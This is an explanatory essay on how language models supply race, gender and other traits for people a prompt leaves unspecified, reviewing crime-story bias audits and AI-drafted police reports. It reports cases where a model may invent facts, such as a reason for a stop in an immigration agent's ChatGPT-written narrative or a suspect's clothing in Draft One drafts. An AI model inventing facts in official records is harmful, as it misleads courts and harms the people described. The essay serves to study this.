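# How AI models fill in race, gender and character when they write about people

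## How a model fills in what a prompt leaves out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often write about invented people. Writers ask them for characters, medical teachers for practice patients, and designers for personas, which are short fictional profiles. These requests usually specify little more than a role, so the model supplies a name, a gender, an age and often a whole history. Researchers study these additions because models repeatedly put the same kinds of people in the same kinds of role, a pattern that is hard to notice when reading one story at a time.

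"Write a short story about a detective questioning a robbery suspect" is a sparse prompt because it names a role and an event but leaves most facts about the person unstated. The model has to fill in what the suspect says, and probably whether the suspect is guilty. It will usually also add a name, a pronoun, an age, clothes, a part of town, a job or the lack of one, a criminal record and a reason for needing money. Race, religion and immigration status are easier to leave out, though a name such as Jamal or Maria suggests some of this even if the story never mentions ethnicity. The model has to fill in most of the same details for the detective.

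A model "fills in" a detail when it supplies one that the prompt left out, and the value it supplies most often is its default. If a model writes that a suspect is 24 without being asked for an age, the age is a spontaneous detail. If the prompt asks for the suspect's age without giving one, the age is an elicited detail. The difference matters a good deal when counting how often a model supplies a detail.

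### One word at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A sampling program draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The suspect looked up, and then", the program has to draw another token, and "he" and "she" are both likely.

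A story can avoid "he" or "she" by repeating "the suspect", using "they", or putting everything in the first person. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found in *Neutrality Bites* that models writing about talking animals often used "it" or kept repeating "the pig". But each way of avoiding the pronoun also has a probability, and a model can be biased towards avoidance just as it can be biased towards "he".

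Each word a model generates becomes part of the input for the words that follow. Once it has written "he" for a suspect, that word can influence the build, job and temper it gives him. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) compared stories that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote from the same opening sentence, pairing those in which the main character became "she" with those in which the same character became "he". The "she" stories dealt more with family and appearance, and the "he" stories more with politics and war. The comparison doesn't show whether the pronoun or the topic came first, because a story that has already turned to war also makes "he" more likely.

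Of the details a model fills in, names bring the most associated traits with them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a name as a single decision that lasts for an entire story. The researchers collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that the same few names kept recurring, including Elara and Elias. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average.

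How strongly a model's lean shows in its output depends partly on a setting called temperature. The model gives each token a raw score *z*, and the sampling program draws the token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. This is the same as raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/*T*, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, for a suspect in a story, "he" has probability 0.6 and "she" 0.4. At temperature 1 the program draws "he" 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it squares both numbers and rescales them, so it draws "he" about 69% of the time, which is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16). If it always takes the most likely word, it chooses "he" for the suspect every time.

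| Temperature | "He" drawn, if the model gives it 0.60 | "He" drawn, if the model gives it 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 58% | 91% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 100% |

Even when the data has only a modest skew, a model can give nearly every invented person the most likely value for a trait. This is modal generation, and one audit has measured it among invented workers.

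The problem in the table's right-hand column would probably be the more common one if most audits didn't run near temperature 1.

 

Temperature 1 does not sharpen a model's probabilities, so if nearly all the outputs are the same at that setting, the probabilities were already lopsided. Raising the temperature does little to even them out, as the 0.95 column shows. Finkley and colleagues ran most of their models at 0.75, 1 and 1.25 and saw no major change in the animals' pronouns. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites Verine and colleagues, who likewise conclude that temperature cannot recover variety that training has removed.

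The two-word example also leaves out that gender often enters a story through a name, and that the sampler sharpens the probabilities of names rather than genders. A model might give six women's names a 10% chance each and the name Elias 40%. At temperature 1, 60% of its characters would be women. At 0.5, about 73% would be men, and a sampler that always takes the most likely name would pick Elias every time.

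### Where the lean comes from

Some of what a model fills in comes from the text it learned from. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the gender shares of occupations in the training text of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the shares in the model's output before any further training.

The text models learn from is a skewed record of the world, because people seldom write down what they take to be obvious. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) calls this reporting bias and studies it through colour, since people seldom mention, for example, that bananas are yellow. For race, *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) starts from the linguistic idea of markedness: American texts typically mention white people without giving their race, but often label everyone else. Groups also differ in how often they appear at all. *Extracting intersectional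 stereotypes from embeddings* finds that powerful groups dominate English-language text and subordinate ones are relatively invisible in it.

A model may well treat an unlabelled suspect as white because its training text did, but that explanation is an inference. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large models overcome some forms of reporting bias, at least for the colours of objects, so gaps in training text do not always carry over into a model's output.

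Models also draw on story conventions to fill in missing details. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model. Other stock characters may not have such a clear origin.

After a model has learned from a mass of text, developers fine-tune it on example answers and usually train it further on which of two answers people prefer. People tend to prefer the familiar answer, so this later training also tends to narrow the output. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that some models end up more varied than the data they should resemble.

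Many researchers also suspect that developers use this stage to diversify or neutralise the people their models describe. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for stories about workers in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in 5. GPT-2 XL, a model from before alignment (training meant to make models helpful and harmless) was common, wrote about men 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues think alignment contributed to the change, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, data and almost everything else, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

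In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested one model, OLMo 3, at four points in its training. The odds that a worker it invented was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a final stage of training on tasks that can be checked automatically. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50% share of women to about 76%.

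The base model cannot follow instructions, so it got a differently worded prompt, and some of the first jump could come from the wording. The later estimates have wide, overlapping intervals, so the climb from stage to stage is less certain than it looks from the estimates alone. To look for a cause, Gadhia and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data and found that female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, while mentions of the chosen occupations were more often male. Neither fact explains the shift. There is fairly good evidence that later training changed the default in OLMo 3, but it is a guess that anyone intended the change.

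Different systems can also have opposite defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two image generators with neutral prompts and found that Google's overwhelmingly drew women, while OpenAI's overwhelmingly drew men. The pooled figure of 61.5% women doesn't describe either generator.

### How an audit works

Nobody can find a model's default by reading one story. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Be Generated?* that an invented character has no true identity to get wrong, so no single output is an error. The evidence is in the distribution of many outputs, and nearly every study collects it in the same way. Researchers write prompts, generate many outputs, extract the characters' attributes, choose a comparator (a distribution to measure the output against) and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

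Chen and colleagues ran one story prompt 75 times for each occupation on each model, then used a program to classify each main character's name as male or female. The program was 98.77% accurate when checked against 3,000 hand-labelled stories. They compared the results with American workforce statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. Across the range of jobs, the models wrote far more women than would be expected from either, but they mostly kept the stereotyped order. When the researchers ranked the jobs from most to least male, the order matched the ratings better than the workforce statistics.

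A small batch of outputs can be misleading about a model's tendencies. If a model writes about men 60% of the time, a batch of 30 stories can easily have anywhere from 43% to 77% men, while a batch of 1,000 will usually have between 57% and 63%.

Extracting a character's race from a story takes a lot of judgement, which is easy to overlook. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) infers race from first names, using records of how real people with each name identify, so a character called Jamal counts as 73.4% Black. Zheng and colleagues' extractor records race only if the text states it, so it would leave Jamal's race blank if the story gave only his name. Both rules are defensible, but they can give very different results for the same stories.

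Bias audits also need to count the times a model declines to answer. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how far to trust another participant's report in a guessing game, varying only the description of that participant. In the worst case, a model declined to assess a Black participant 46% of the time and a white one 9%. When the models did answer, they trusted the Black participant slightly more, so an audit that excluded non-answers would have missed the problem.

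The most contested step is choosing what to compare the output with. A comparator becomes a target only if someone argues that the output should match it.

Audits also differ in what the prompt gives away:

- **Nothing stated.** The prompt gives a role or situation, and the researchers count who appears. This is the design for finding defaults.
- **One trait stated.** The prompt fixes, say, the character's religion, and the researchers look at what comes with it. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, work this way.
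- **One trait swapped.** The researchers change a single attribute, hold the rest of the prompt fixed and compare the outputs. This is a counterfactual test, and Arnold and colleagues' guessing game is an example.

Swapping the trait stated in a prompt gives the strongest evidence of cause, because the researcher sets the trait. But it can't show whom the model would write about if the prompt didn't state the trait. Gadhia and colleagues tested the same worker profiles with and without a stated gender. When gender was stated, later training made the content of stories about men much more varied, with a far smaller effect on stories about women. When gender was left out, that gap largely disappeared.

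When a study requires a model to state a person's race, the result may not show what the model would have written otherwise. Zheng and colleagues ran some prompts that required a race, a religion and a sexual orientation, and others that did not mention them. Without the requirement, gender was the only attribute they could compare across all their models.

In an early study from 2021, Lucy and Bamman gave GPT-3 opening sentences from 402 contemporary books and compared its continuations with the originals. Both had more male characters than female ones, and using a powerful verb for a woman in the opening sentence did not close the gap between how powerful GPT-3 made women and men. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 personas of people with a stated race and gender, then looked for the words that distinguished each group from the unmarked default, white people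 or men. The personas contained more stereotypes than descriptions people had written from the same kind of prompt, though most of the stereotypes were flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic" for Black characters. Because these models are old, the studies' methods are now more useful than their findings.

### Omission, stereotyping and subordination

Shieh and colleagues sort the harms they look for into these three categories and measure the first and last with simple ratios. Omission means that a group appears among generated people much less often than in the comparator. They measure it by dividing the group's share of characters by its share of the comparator. A group that makes up 12% of the population and 3% of the characters scores 0.25.

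Cheng and colleagues define a stereotype as a trait that people broadly associate with a group in a way that reinforces an existing hierarchy, so even a compliment can qualify. Le Jeune and colleagues measure how strongly a trait is associated with a group using lift, which is how common the trait is among characters of that group divided by how common it is among all characters. If 5% of all characters clean houses for a living and 20% of the Latina characters do, the lift is 4. A panel of human raters separately judges whether the association is harmful.

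A group is subordinated when its characters tend to get the weaker role, as the person who is helped, taught or judged. Shieh and colleagues measure this by dividing a group's share of the weaker roles by its share of the stronger ones. A group that makes up 20% of the struggling students and 5% of the star students who tutor them scores 4. The ratio doesn't depend on how often the group appears overall, so adding characters from an omitted group can fix the omission but worsen the subordination if the new characters all get weaker roles.

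## Suspects in AI-written crime stories

In OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described an early test of whom a language model portrays as a criminal. They used GPT-2, which, unlike later chatbots, could only continue text it was given. They gave it openings about criminals, suspects and victims, collected at least 100 continuations of each, and read them, noting each person's gender or race.

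The criminals in GPT-2's stories were mostly men, and their crimes ranged from shootings to cybercrime. Suspects were most often "white" or "black". Victims were slightly more often men than women. Male victims tended to suffer shootings, beatings and stabbings, while female victims tended to suffer sexual misconduct and domestic abuse. A comparison of two sizes of GPT-2, one about twice as large as the other, found no significant difference in gender or race.

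The sample texts about suspects all begin "Police describe the suspect as". One continues with a white man in a "Lemonade Stand" T-shirt, another with a stocky black man in eye shadow. They imitate local crime news, where police descriptions often start with race and sex. GPT-2 had learned from web pages that included the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC and CNN, so an opening like this all but required a race. The result is evidence of which race GPT-2 supplied when the genre called for one, but not of how often it would have mentioned race in, say, a short story about a burglar. Solaiman and colleagues warn that the result might change with a different word, such as "lawbreaker" or "criminal".

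GPT-2's output could reflect both American crime statistics and skewed reporting. In 2017, men accounted for 73% of arrests in the United States. White people accounted for most arrests, but Black people, who made up 13% of the population, accounted for 27%.

Statistics and reporting are different explanations, though. *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Dixon and Linz, which found that television news showed Black and Latino people as lawbreakers more often than official crime statistics would predict. A model that faithfully copied such coverage would overrepresent them as lawbreakers too. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the suspects in GPT-2's training text.

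### 2,400 invented offenders

For *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024) collected 2,400 crime stories from four models of that year. Each model wrote 100 stories of about 500 words for each of six crimes: robbery, fraud, murder, drug offences, drunk driving and vandalism. The researchers compared the offenders in the stories with FBI figures. On average, the models deviated from those figures by 54% for gender, 28% for race and 17% for age.

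| Deviation from FBI figures | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67 | 45 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57 | 19 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72 | 24 | 13 |
| Average | 54 | 28 | 17 |

Mirza and colleagues describe these numbers as standard deviations from the real-world data, so they show how large a model's errors are but not their direction. Someone who saw only the gender average might well assume that the models had put too many men in their crime stories.

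Gemini 1.5 Pro instead wrote far too few male offenders. Men make up 74% of drunk drivers and 64% of fraudsters in FBI data, but 96% of Gemini's offenders were women for every crime except murder. Men were 53% of its murderers, compared with 88% in the FBI data. Llama 3 also wrote far too few men. The share of men among its fraudsters was at least 60 points below the FBI's, so at most about 4% were men.

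Mirza and colleagues say that GPT-4o overrepresented men and that Claude 3 Opus was more balanced, but their results for individual crimes don't fit either description very well. In GPT-4o's murder stories, the share of murderers who were men differed from the FBI's figure by more than 35 percentage points. The FBI's figure is 88%, which a model can exceed by at most 12 points, so GPT-4o must have underrepresented men.

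Claude 3 Opus was off by 55 to 80 points for fraud, murder and robbery. By the same arithmetic, errors that large can only mean too few men. For the other three crimes it was off by 15 to 25 points, with too many men. Claude's murderers were mostly women and its drunk drivers overwhelmingly men. Its stories look balanced only if these opposite errors are averaged across crimes, which a reader of any one story would not see.

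The models also erred in both directions on race. Gemini wrote far fewer white offenders than the FBI data would suggest, with a gap of 51.5 points for drunk driving. The other three models generally wrote too many white offenders and too few Black ones. Mirza and colleagues state this correctly in their conclusion, but an earlier summary in their paper says that all four models overrepresented white people, which their Gemini results contradict. The average of 28% therefore combines errors in opposite directions, and it would be about 22% without Gemini.

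Accuracy also varied with the crime, which a single race score for Claude does not show. In Claude's robbery stories, the shares of white and Black offenders were both within 3 points of the FBI figures, but in its murder stories they were off by 30 points for white offenders and 45 for Black offenders.

### What the prompt asked for

These numbers are not good evidence of the models' defaults, because the prompt required the models to mention certain details. It said that race, ethnicity, age and gender "should not play a role" but that the story had to mention them anyway, "so that my government can help them". Every mention of race in the 2,400 stories was therefore elicited, and a model that would normally leave out an offender's race had to pick one.

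The wording may also have affected which one it picked, because a request to help the offender encourages a model to write a sympathetic character, perhaps a struggling mother who steals or a woman who drinks after a bereavement. That could account for some of Gemini's 96%, but this is a guess, because Mirza and colleagues didn't run the same stories without the sentence about government help.

Zheng and colleagues used a better design, because they ran their prompts both with and without a demand for identity details and could see what the demand changed. Mirza and colleagues always included the demand, so their study shows only which race a model gives when the prompt requires one.

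### Models that classify their own stories

Mirza and colleagues used the same four models that had written the 2,400 stories to record who was in them. In the prompt, they told the model that a detective needed help with a case and instructed it to fill in a template with the offender's gender, age, ethnicity and race.

The template had no option for "not stated", which can badly distort a count. Suppose that of 100 stories, 40 describe a white offender, 30 describe a Black one and 30 give no race, despite the instruction. If the classifier labels those 30 offenders "white", the audit will show 70% of offenders as white, compared with 57% among the stories that gave a race.

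The race results also had categories only for Black, white and Asian people, so an offender whom the story calls Latina has no category of her own. The sample answer in the classifier's prompt paired "Hispanic" with "White", which might have led the models to count such characters as white. Claude's murder stories suggest that the categories mattered. If the share of white murderers was 30 percentage points too high and the share of Black murderers was 45 points too low, the remaining 15 points must have gone to Asian characters or to people who fit none of the three groups.

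The audit is also partly circular, because the same models write and classify the stories. Suppose a model writes about a robber called Marcus from a poor part of town without stating his race, then answers "Black" when asked for it. The audit records a Black robber, but the story gave only a name and a neighbourhood, so the association may have come in when the model classified the story. Having all four models classify every story gives some protection against one model's quirks, but much less against an association that all four learned from similar text.

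Scientific American's *Even ChatGPT Says ChatGPT Is Racially Biased* describes a much smaller experiment, in which the clinical psychologist Craig Piers asked GPT-3.5 for stories containing the words "crime", "knife" and "police", plus either "black" or "white". Piers then had ChatGPT rate how threatening its own stories were on a five-point scale. The six "black" stories averaged 3.8 and the six "white" ones 2.6. The "black" stories took place in cities and the "white" ones in quiet suburbs, where the crime came as a shock.

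Piers sees this as strong circumstantial evidence of racial bias. But "black" and "white" are also colours, and in the two stories Piers prints in full, they describe leather jackets, alleyways and snow. Neither story gives anyone's race. ChatGPT cited the phrase "blackened alleyways" to explain its high rating for the "black" story. The same association between black and menace had shaped the story and then raised its score. A human reader might have rated the stories the same way, but ChatGPT's ratings aren't an independent check on its own writing.

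Automatic classification can still be useful, since people can't hand-label hundreds of thousands of stories. Le Jeune and colleagues also rely on language models, using three together to extract details from each story. But it's important that people check a sample, as Chen and colleagues did with names. Mirza and colleagues reviewed the gender labels by hand but describe no such check for race or age, so their gender results are more reliable.

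Models are less reliable when they have to make judgments as well as extract information. Le Jeune and colleagues asked models and people to rate how harmful various associations were, and the ratings broadly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about immigration status, religion and income, and overrated it for gender. Immigration and poverty come up often in crime stories, so an audit that relies on a model to judge which stories are prejudiced may miss some of the worst ones.

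### Arrests as a comparator

The FBI figures that Mirza and colleagues used are another problem because they come from the bureau's 2019 arrest tables. Some of the people arrested were innocent, and many offenders never appear in the tables. The tables also count arrests rather than individuals, so a person arrested three times in a year counts three times.

Arrests reflect offending more closely for some crimes than for others. The police usually learn of a murder wherever it happens. They find many drug offences and drunk drivers by looking for them, so arrest figures for these crimes depend a good deal on which streets they patrol and whom they stop. A model could match the drug-arrest figures exactly and still give readers a false idea of who uses drugs.

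Whether a model appears to overrepresent or underrepresent Black people among suspects can depend on the comparison group. If 27% of a model's suspects are Black, it scores 1 against the 2017 arrest figures on the ratio that Shieh and colleagues use for omission, meaning that the shares match. Against the US population it scores 2.1, because Black people appear among its suspects at about twice their share of the country. If the model cut the figure to 13%, it would match the population but score 0.48 against arrests, which Mirza and colleagues would record as underrepresentation of Black offenders.

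They interpret deviations from the arrest data as a sign that efforts to reduce bias may have gone too far. That may be right about gender in Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories, where 96% of drunk drivers were women, compared with 26% in the arrest data. Arrest practices are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The inference is weaker for race, because policing affects the racial makeup of arrests more. It also assumes that the stories take place in the United States. The prompt mentioned "my government" without naming a country, so a model could reasonably have set its story anywhere.

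### When the model chooses the culprit

*Casting criminals* (Sheikhi, 2026) avoids arrest data by fixing the characters' identities and letting the model decide who is guilty. Each prompt states the nationality, religion, gender and migration background of four characters and asks for a crime story that identifies the criminal. Sheikhi gave 2,712 of these prompts, covering 43 nationalities and six religions, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

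The baseline can then come from the cast itself. If a story has four characters, one of them Chinese and three of them women, and the model picks its one criminal at random, the criminal will be Chinese 25% of the time and a woman 75% of the time. This baseline doesn't require data on who commits crimes in the real world.

Sheikhi measured how far each group departed from its expected share and found the largest biases for nationality. Claude made Chinese characters the criminal "33% above baseline", and ChatGPT did so 17% above it. "33% above baseline" could mean a relative increase, such as from 25% to 33%, or an increase of 33 percentage points, such as from 25% to 58%.

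| How often a Chinese character is guilty, if chance is 25% | Relative increase | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 33% above baseline | 33% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, 17% above baseline | 29% | 42% |

In the summary of the results, Sheikhi doesn't say which reading is correct. Claude makes the Chinese character guilty in about one in three stories under the relative reading, and in well over half under the other.

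Whether chance could explain these results depends on which reading is correct. If all 43 nationalities appeared equally often, each would appear in about 250 of a model's stories and be the criminal's nationality in about 63. Chance alone would usually keep that number roughly between 49 and 77. On the relative reading, the criminal was Chinese in about 74 of GPT-4o's stories, which is within that range, and in about 84 of Claude's, which is above it. But with 43 nationalities, chance would push at least one that far in a little under a tenth of such studies. On the percentage-point reading, the counts would be about 106 for GPT-4o and 146 for Claude, too high for chance to explain.

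Sheikhi describes both models' biases as significant and consistent, which fits the percentage-point reading somewhat better. But those words may apply to the whole pattern of results, so they aren't conclusive. Both models were biased against Chinese characters, but the size of each model's bias is uncertain by a factor of about four.

Some separate evidence suggests that the label itself matters. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all four models tested gave statements lower agreement ratings when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" rather than just "a person". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, about 6%. Distrusting a speaker isn't the same as suspecting someone of a crime, but a bias that appears in both tasks is less likely to be an accident of Sheikhi's prompts.

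The two models differed on gender and birthplace. Claude made women and foreign-born characters guilty more often than expected. GPT-4o was more even on gender and, in Sheikhi's words, "favours natives", which apparently means it chose them more often as culprits. Prejudice against outsiders would therefore fit Claude's results but not GPT-4o's.

The genre could be part of the explanation. In a whodunit, the obvious suspect is often innocent, and a writer who expects readers to suspect the immigrant may well make the native-born neighbour guilty. If a model has learned that convention, its choice of culprit reflects both who seems criminal and who would make a good surprise. Counting culprits can't separate these two influences, but asking for a plain news report about the same four people might.

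Sheikhi also found that the richness of the vocabulary varied with the characters' demographic groups. Characters from two groups could therefore be guilty equally often but be written about differently, which a count of culprits would miss.

### Crime news and newer models

Newsrooms already use language models for summaries and headlines, which raises the question of whether a model writing up a crime would add a suspect's race when its source had left it out. Long and colleagues come closest to studying crime news, but they tested which cases a model would cover, not how it would write about them.

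Researchers had eight models act as the assignment editor of a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, the model read 20 invented missing-person cases, with race and gender assigned at random, and chose a few for in-depth reporting. When the cases stated race, seven of the eight models chose Black people more often than white people, and GPT-4o chose them about twice as often. The eighth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the two groups almost equally often.

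This is the reverse of "missing white woman syndrome", American news media's habit of giving missing white women far more attention than other missing people. So these models weren't simply copying the news they had learned from. Long and colleagues suspect that later training overcorrected for old biases, but they also suggest the models might associate race with vulnerability. They can't tell which explanation is right, and neither would let us predict whom a model would name as the kidnapper.

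The more useful result for crime stories is that the preference depended mostly on race labels. When Long and colleagues replaced the labels with names that suggest race, most of the preference disappeared, though GPT-4o and Mistral Large kept a smaller one. The strong preference returned when the cases gave both a name and a label.

A stated race can thus have an effect that a suggestive name doesn't. Sheikhi's prompts state four traits for every character, which few real requests for a crime story would do. The models might have chosen different culprits if the prompts had given only names. An audit that relies on stated traits could therefore overstate a bias, or miss one that appears only with names.

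Instructions may also affect bias. Long and colleagues report in their conference paper that many versions of the instructions produced nearly identical results. On a later poster, which includes newer models, they report that instructions such as "equal treatment" or "promote social justice" did change the amount of bias.

The crime-story results come from older models. Sheikhi's 2026 article used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which date from 2024, as do all four models that Mirza and colleagues tested. Related studies cover newer models. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) includes eleven models, but in its race scenarios the caller either describes the suspect as a Black man or gives no race, and the model has to respond to the call. Le Jeune and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found harmful associations in every model they tested.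 The stories in their study start from general situations, such as going to a job interview, so they offer little evidence about suspects.

Models from 2024 differed so much in their default suspects that guessing a current model's default from those results would be risky. When asked for a story about a drunk driver, GPT-4o usually wrote about a man, while Gemini 1.5 Pro almost always wrote about a woman.

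## Police reports drafted from thin input

Unlike crime stories, police reports describe real people, so a detail a model fills in can be false. The ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties organisation, says a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors and defence lawyers read it early in a case, and it can affect the charges, the plea offer and the sentence.

### The Chicago footnote

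In autumn 2025, federal immigration agents carried out Operation Midway Blitz, a large arrest campaign in and around Chicago. Journalists, protesters and clergy sued over agents' use of force against them, and federal judge Sara Ellis ordered limits on it. She explained the order on 20 November in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (Ellis, 2025). She found the government's evidence not credible, largely because agents' written reports did not match their body-camera footage.

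In one footnote of the 233-page opinion, Ellis writes that at least one agent gave ChatGPT "a brief sentence about an encounter and several images" and had it write the narrative part of a report. Ellis cites the first 42 seconds of a body-camera video from 3 October as evidence. Ellis adds that if agents do write use-of-force reports with ChatGPT, they become even less credible, and that the practice "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

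The footnote establishes that one agent made one such request. It doesn't mention race or state that the report was about force, that the agent filed ChatGPT's text, or that anything in the text was false. Some coverage went further. Gizmodo wrote that the agent "reportedly submitted" the output as the report.

Ellis ordered the release of 43 video clips, and the Chicago Tribune's *Bodycam footage from Operation Midway Blitz released* (2025) describes one that appears to be the clip in the footnote. At 8:48 a.m., an agent in the passenger seat of a car types "Long format like yesterday's" into ChatGPT on his phone. The reply introduces a narrative in line with the operation's "go-by", apparently a template. According to the reply, the narrative includes identifiers from documents the agent had provided.

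The first-person narrative gives the agent over six years of experience and thousands of interviews and apprehensions, and places him at the address of a Home Depot. He sees a man "loitering while seated in a vehicle" and, "based on his behavior", begins "a consensual encounter". The text continues past the bottom of the screen, and the agent doesn't scroll down.

ChatGPT may have made up a reason for approaching the man. The visible text mentions nothing the man did apart from sitting in a vehicle, and an officer needs no grounds for suspicion to start a "consensual encounter", a legal term for a conversation that the other person is free to leave. But the Tribune's account doesn't include everything the agent typed or uploaded. He may have written that the man was loitering, and the stock phrases may have come from the template or the previous day's report. Without the whole conversation,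 nobody can tell what the agent supplied and what the model added.

The reference to documents also means that some of the "several images" described in the footnote may have been photographs of paperwork rather than of the scene. If so, ChatGPT would have had better information about names and dates than about what anyone did. The visible part of the narrative includes the man's sex but not his race or ethnicity.

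Ellis also lists errors in agents' reports that she does not link to ChatGPT, and people can make such errors without a chatbot. Agents wrote that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but Ellis found that the video showed agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside. Another agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the footage showed them simply standing there when agents first used force.

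In March 2026, after the plaintiffs had moved to drop the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated Ellis's injunction in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026). It called the injunction's factual and legal foundations "up for debate" and gave as an example her finding that the government's witnesses were categorically not credible. It also said that future cases should not adopt her findings without more detailed analysis. The public can still watch the clip, so there is evidence apart from her findings that an agent used ChatGPT. The suggestion that ChatGPT explains inaccurate reports depends on those findings and was already tentative.

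Experts were alarmed mainly by how little the agent seemed to have given the model. Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, quotes University of South Carolina criminologist Ian Adams as saying of such a request, "you're begging it to make up facts". American courts judge police force largely from the perspective of the officer who used it, so a report needs to record what that officer saw and thought. A model given one sentence and a few pictures has almost none of this information, but it will still produce a full narrative if asked for one.

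### How Draft One works

Products made for police usually start with more information. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes systems that draft reports from facts an officer types in, a spoken interview with the officer, or body-camera recordings. The most popular, Axon's Draft One, works from recordings. Axon is also the largest supplier of body cameras to American police.

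The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) and an investigation by EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describe the process in similar terms:

1. The officer's body camera records the incident. Draft One uses only the sound, so it has no direct information about anything that nobody mentioned aloud.
2. Software turns the speech into a transcript.
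3. A language model, a variant of the one behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer can ask for anything from a short synopsis to a detailed account.
4. The draft includes bracketed blanks for things the recording may not supply, such as what a suspect looked like. The officer has to fill in or delete each blank before continuing.
5. The officer corrects the rest of the text. Departments can turn on a setting that plants obvious errors in every draft, which the officer must remove.
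6. The officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that the edited text matches the officer's recollection. Departments can change this statement or turn it off.
7. The officer copies the text into the department's records system and closes the window, and the draft disappears.

The blanks are the main difference from the Chicago case. Suppose a woman tells an officer that a man ran off with her bag, and nobody says what he looked like. An officer who reads "A man [describe appearance] took the bag" can see that something is missing. But "a man in a dark hoodie" looks just like a detail from the recording, and an officer who saw several men that night might not notice that it's invented.

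But blanks help only where the software inserts them. It is fairly easy to anticipate that a report will need a description of the suspect, but much harder to mark every place where the wording goes beyond the evidence. EFF asks what would happen if a draft said that someone "made a threatening gesture", which the model could only have guessed from the audio. It also asks whether a model might treat "yeah" from someone who is only listening as agreement or even a confession. Neither case would obviously trigger a blank.

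A blank can also encourage a guess. If a draft asked for a suspect's race and the officer wasn't sure, the easiest way to finish would be to enter one anyway. Mirza and colleagues' prompt put similar pressure on models by requiring a race for every offender. Officers using Draft One can delete a blank instead, but EFF worries that they can do so quickly and without adding anything.

Because Draft One works only from audio, race can enter a draft only through what the model hears, such as a dispatcher's description, a name or a way of speaking. Code Four, a product from a new startup, also uses video, so its model could supply a description that Draft One would leave to the officer. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record that AI can struggle to interpret the faces of people from minorities, and he worries that it will also misread their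 expressions and body language. His concern is about such systems in general and isn't based on a test of Code Four.

### What "creativity turned off" can prevent

A vendor may say that it has turned a model's creativity off or down. If this means lowering the temperature, the program more consistently picks the words with the highest probability. That should prevent some odd embellishments and make repeated drafts of the same incident more alike, but a probable word can still be false.

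Suppose a recording mentions a suspect's jacket but not its colour, and the model gives a 60% chance to leaving the colour out and a 40% chance to adding "dark". At temperature 1, it would invent the colour in 40% of drafts. If it always took the most likely option, it would never invent the colour. If the chances were reversed, it would do so in every draft. Lowering the temperature can therefore remove an invented detail or put it in every draft, depending on which option was already more likely.

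The system can reliably avoid inventing a colour only if it detects that the colour is missing and either omits it or leaves a blank. Instructions and further training can encourage this, but changing the temperature alone can't. Changing the temperature also can't correct the software's errors in transcribing accented speech or slang.

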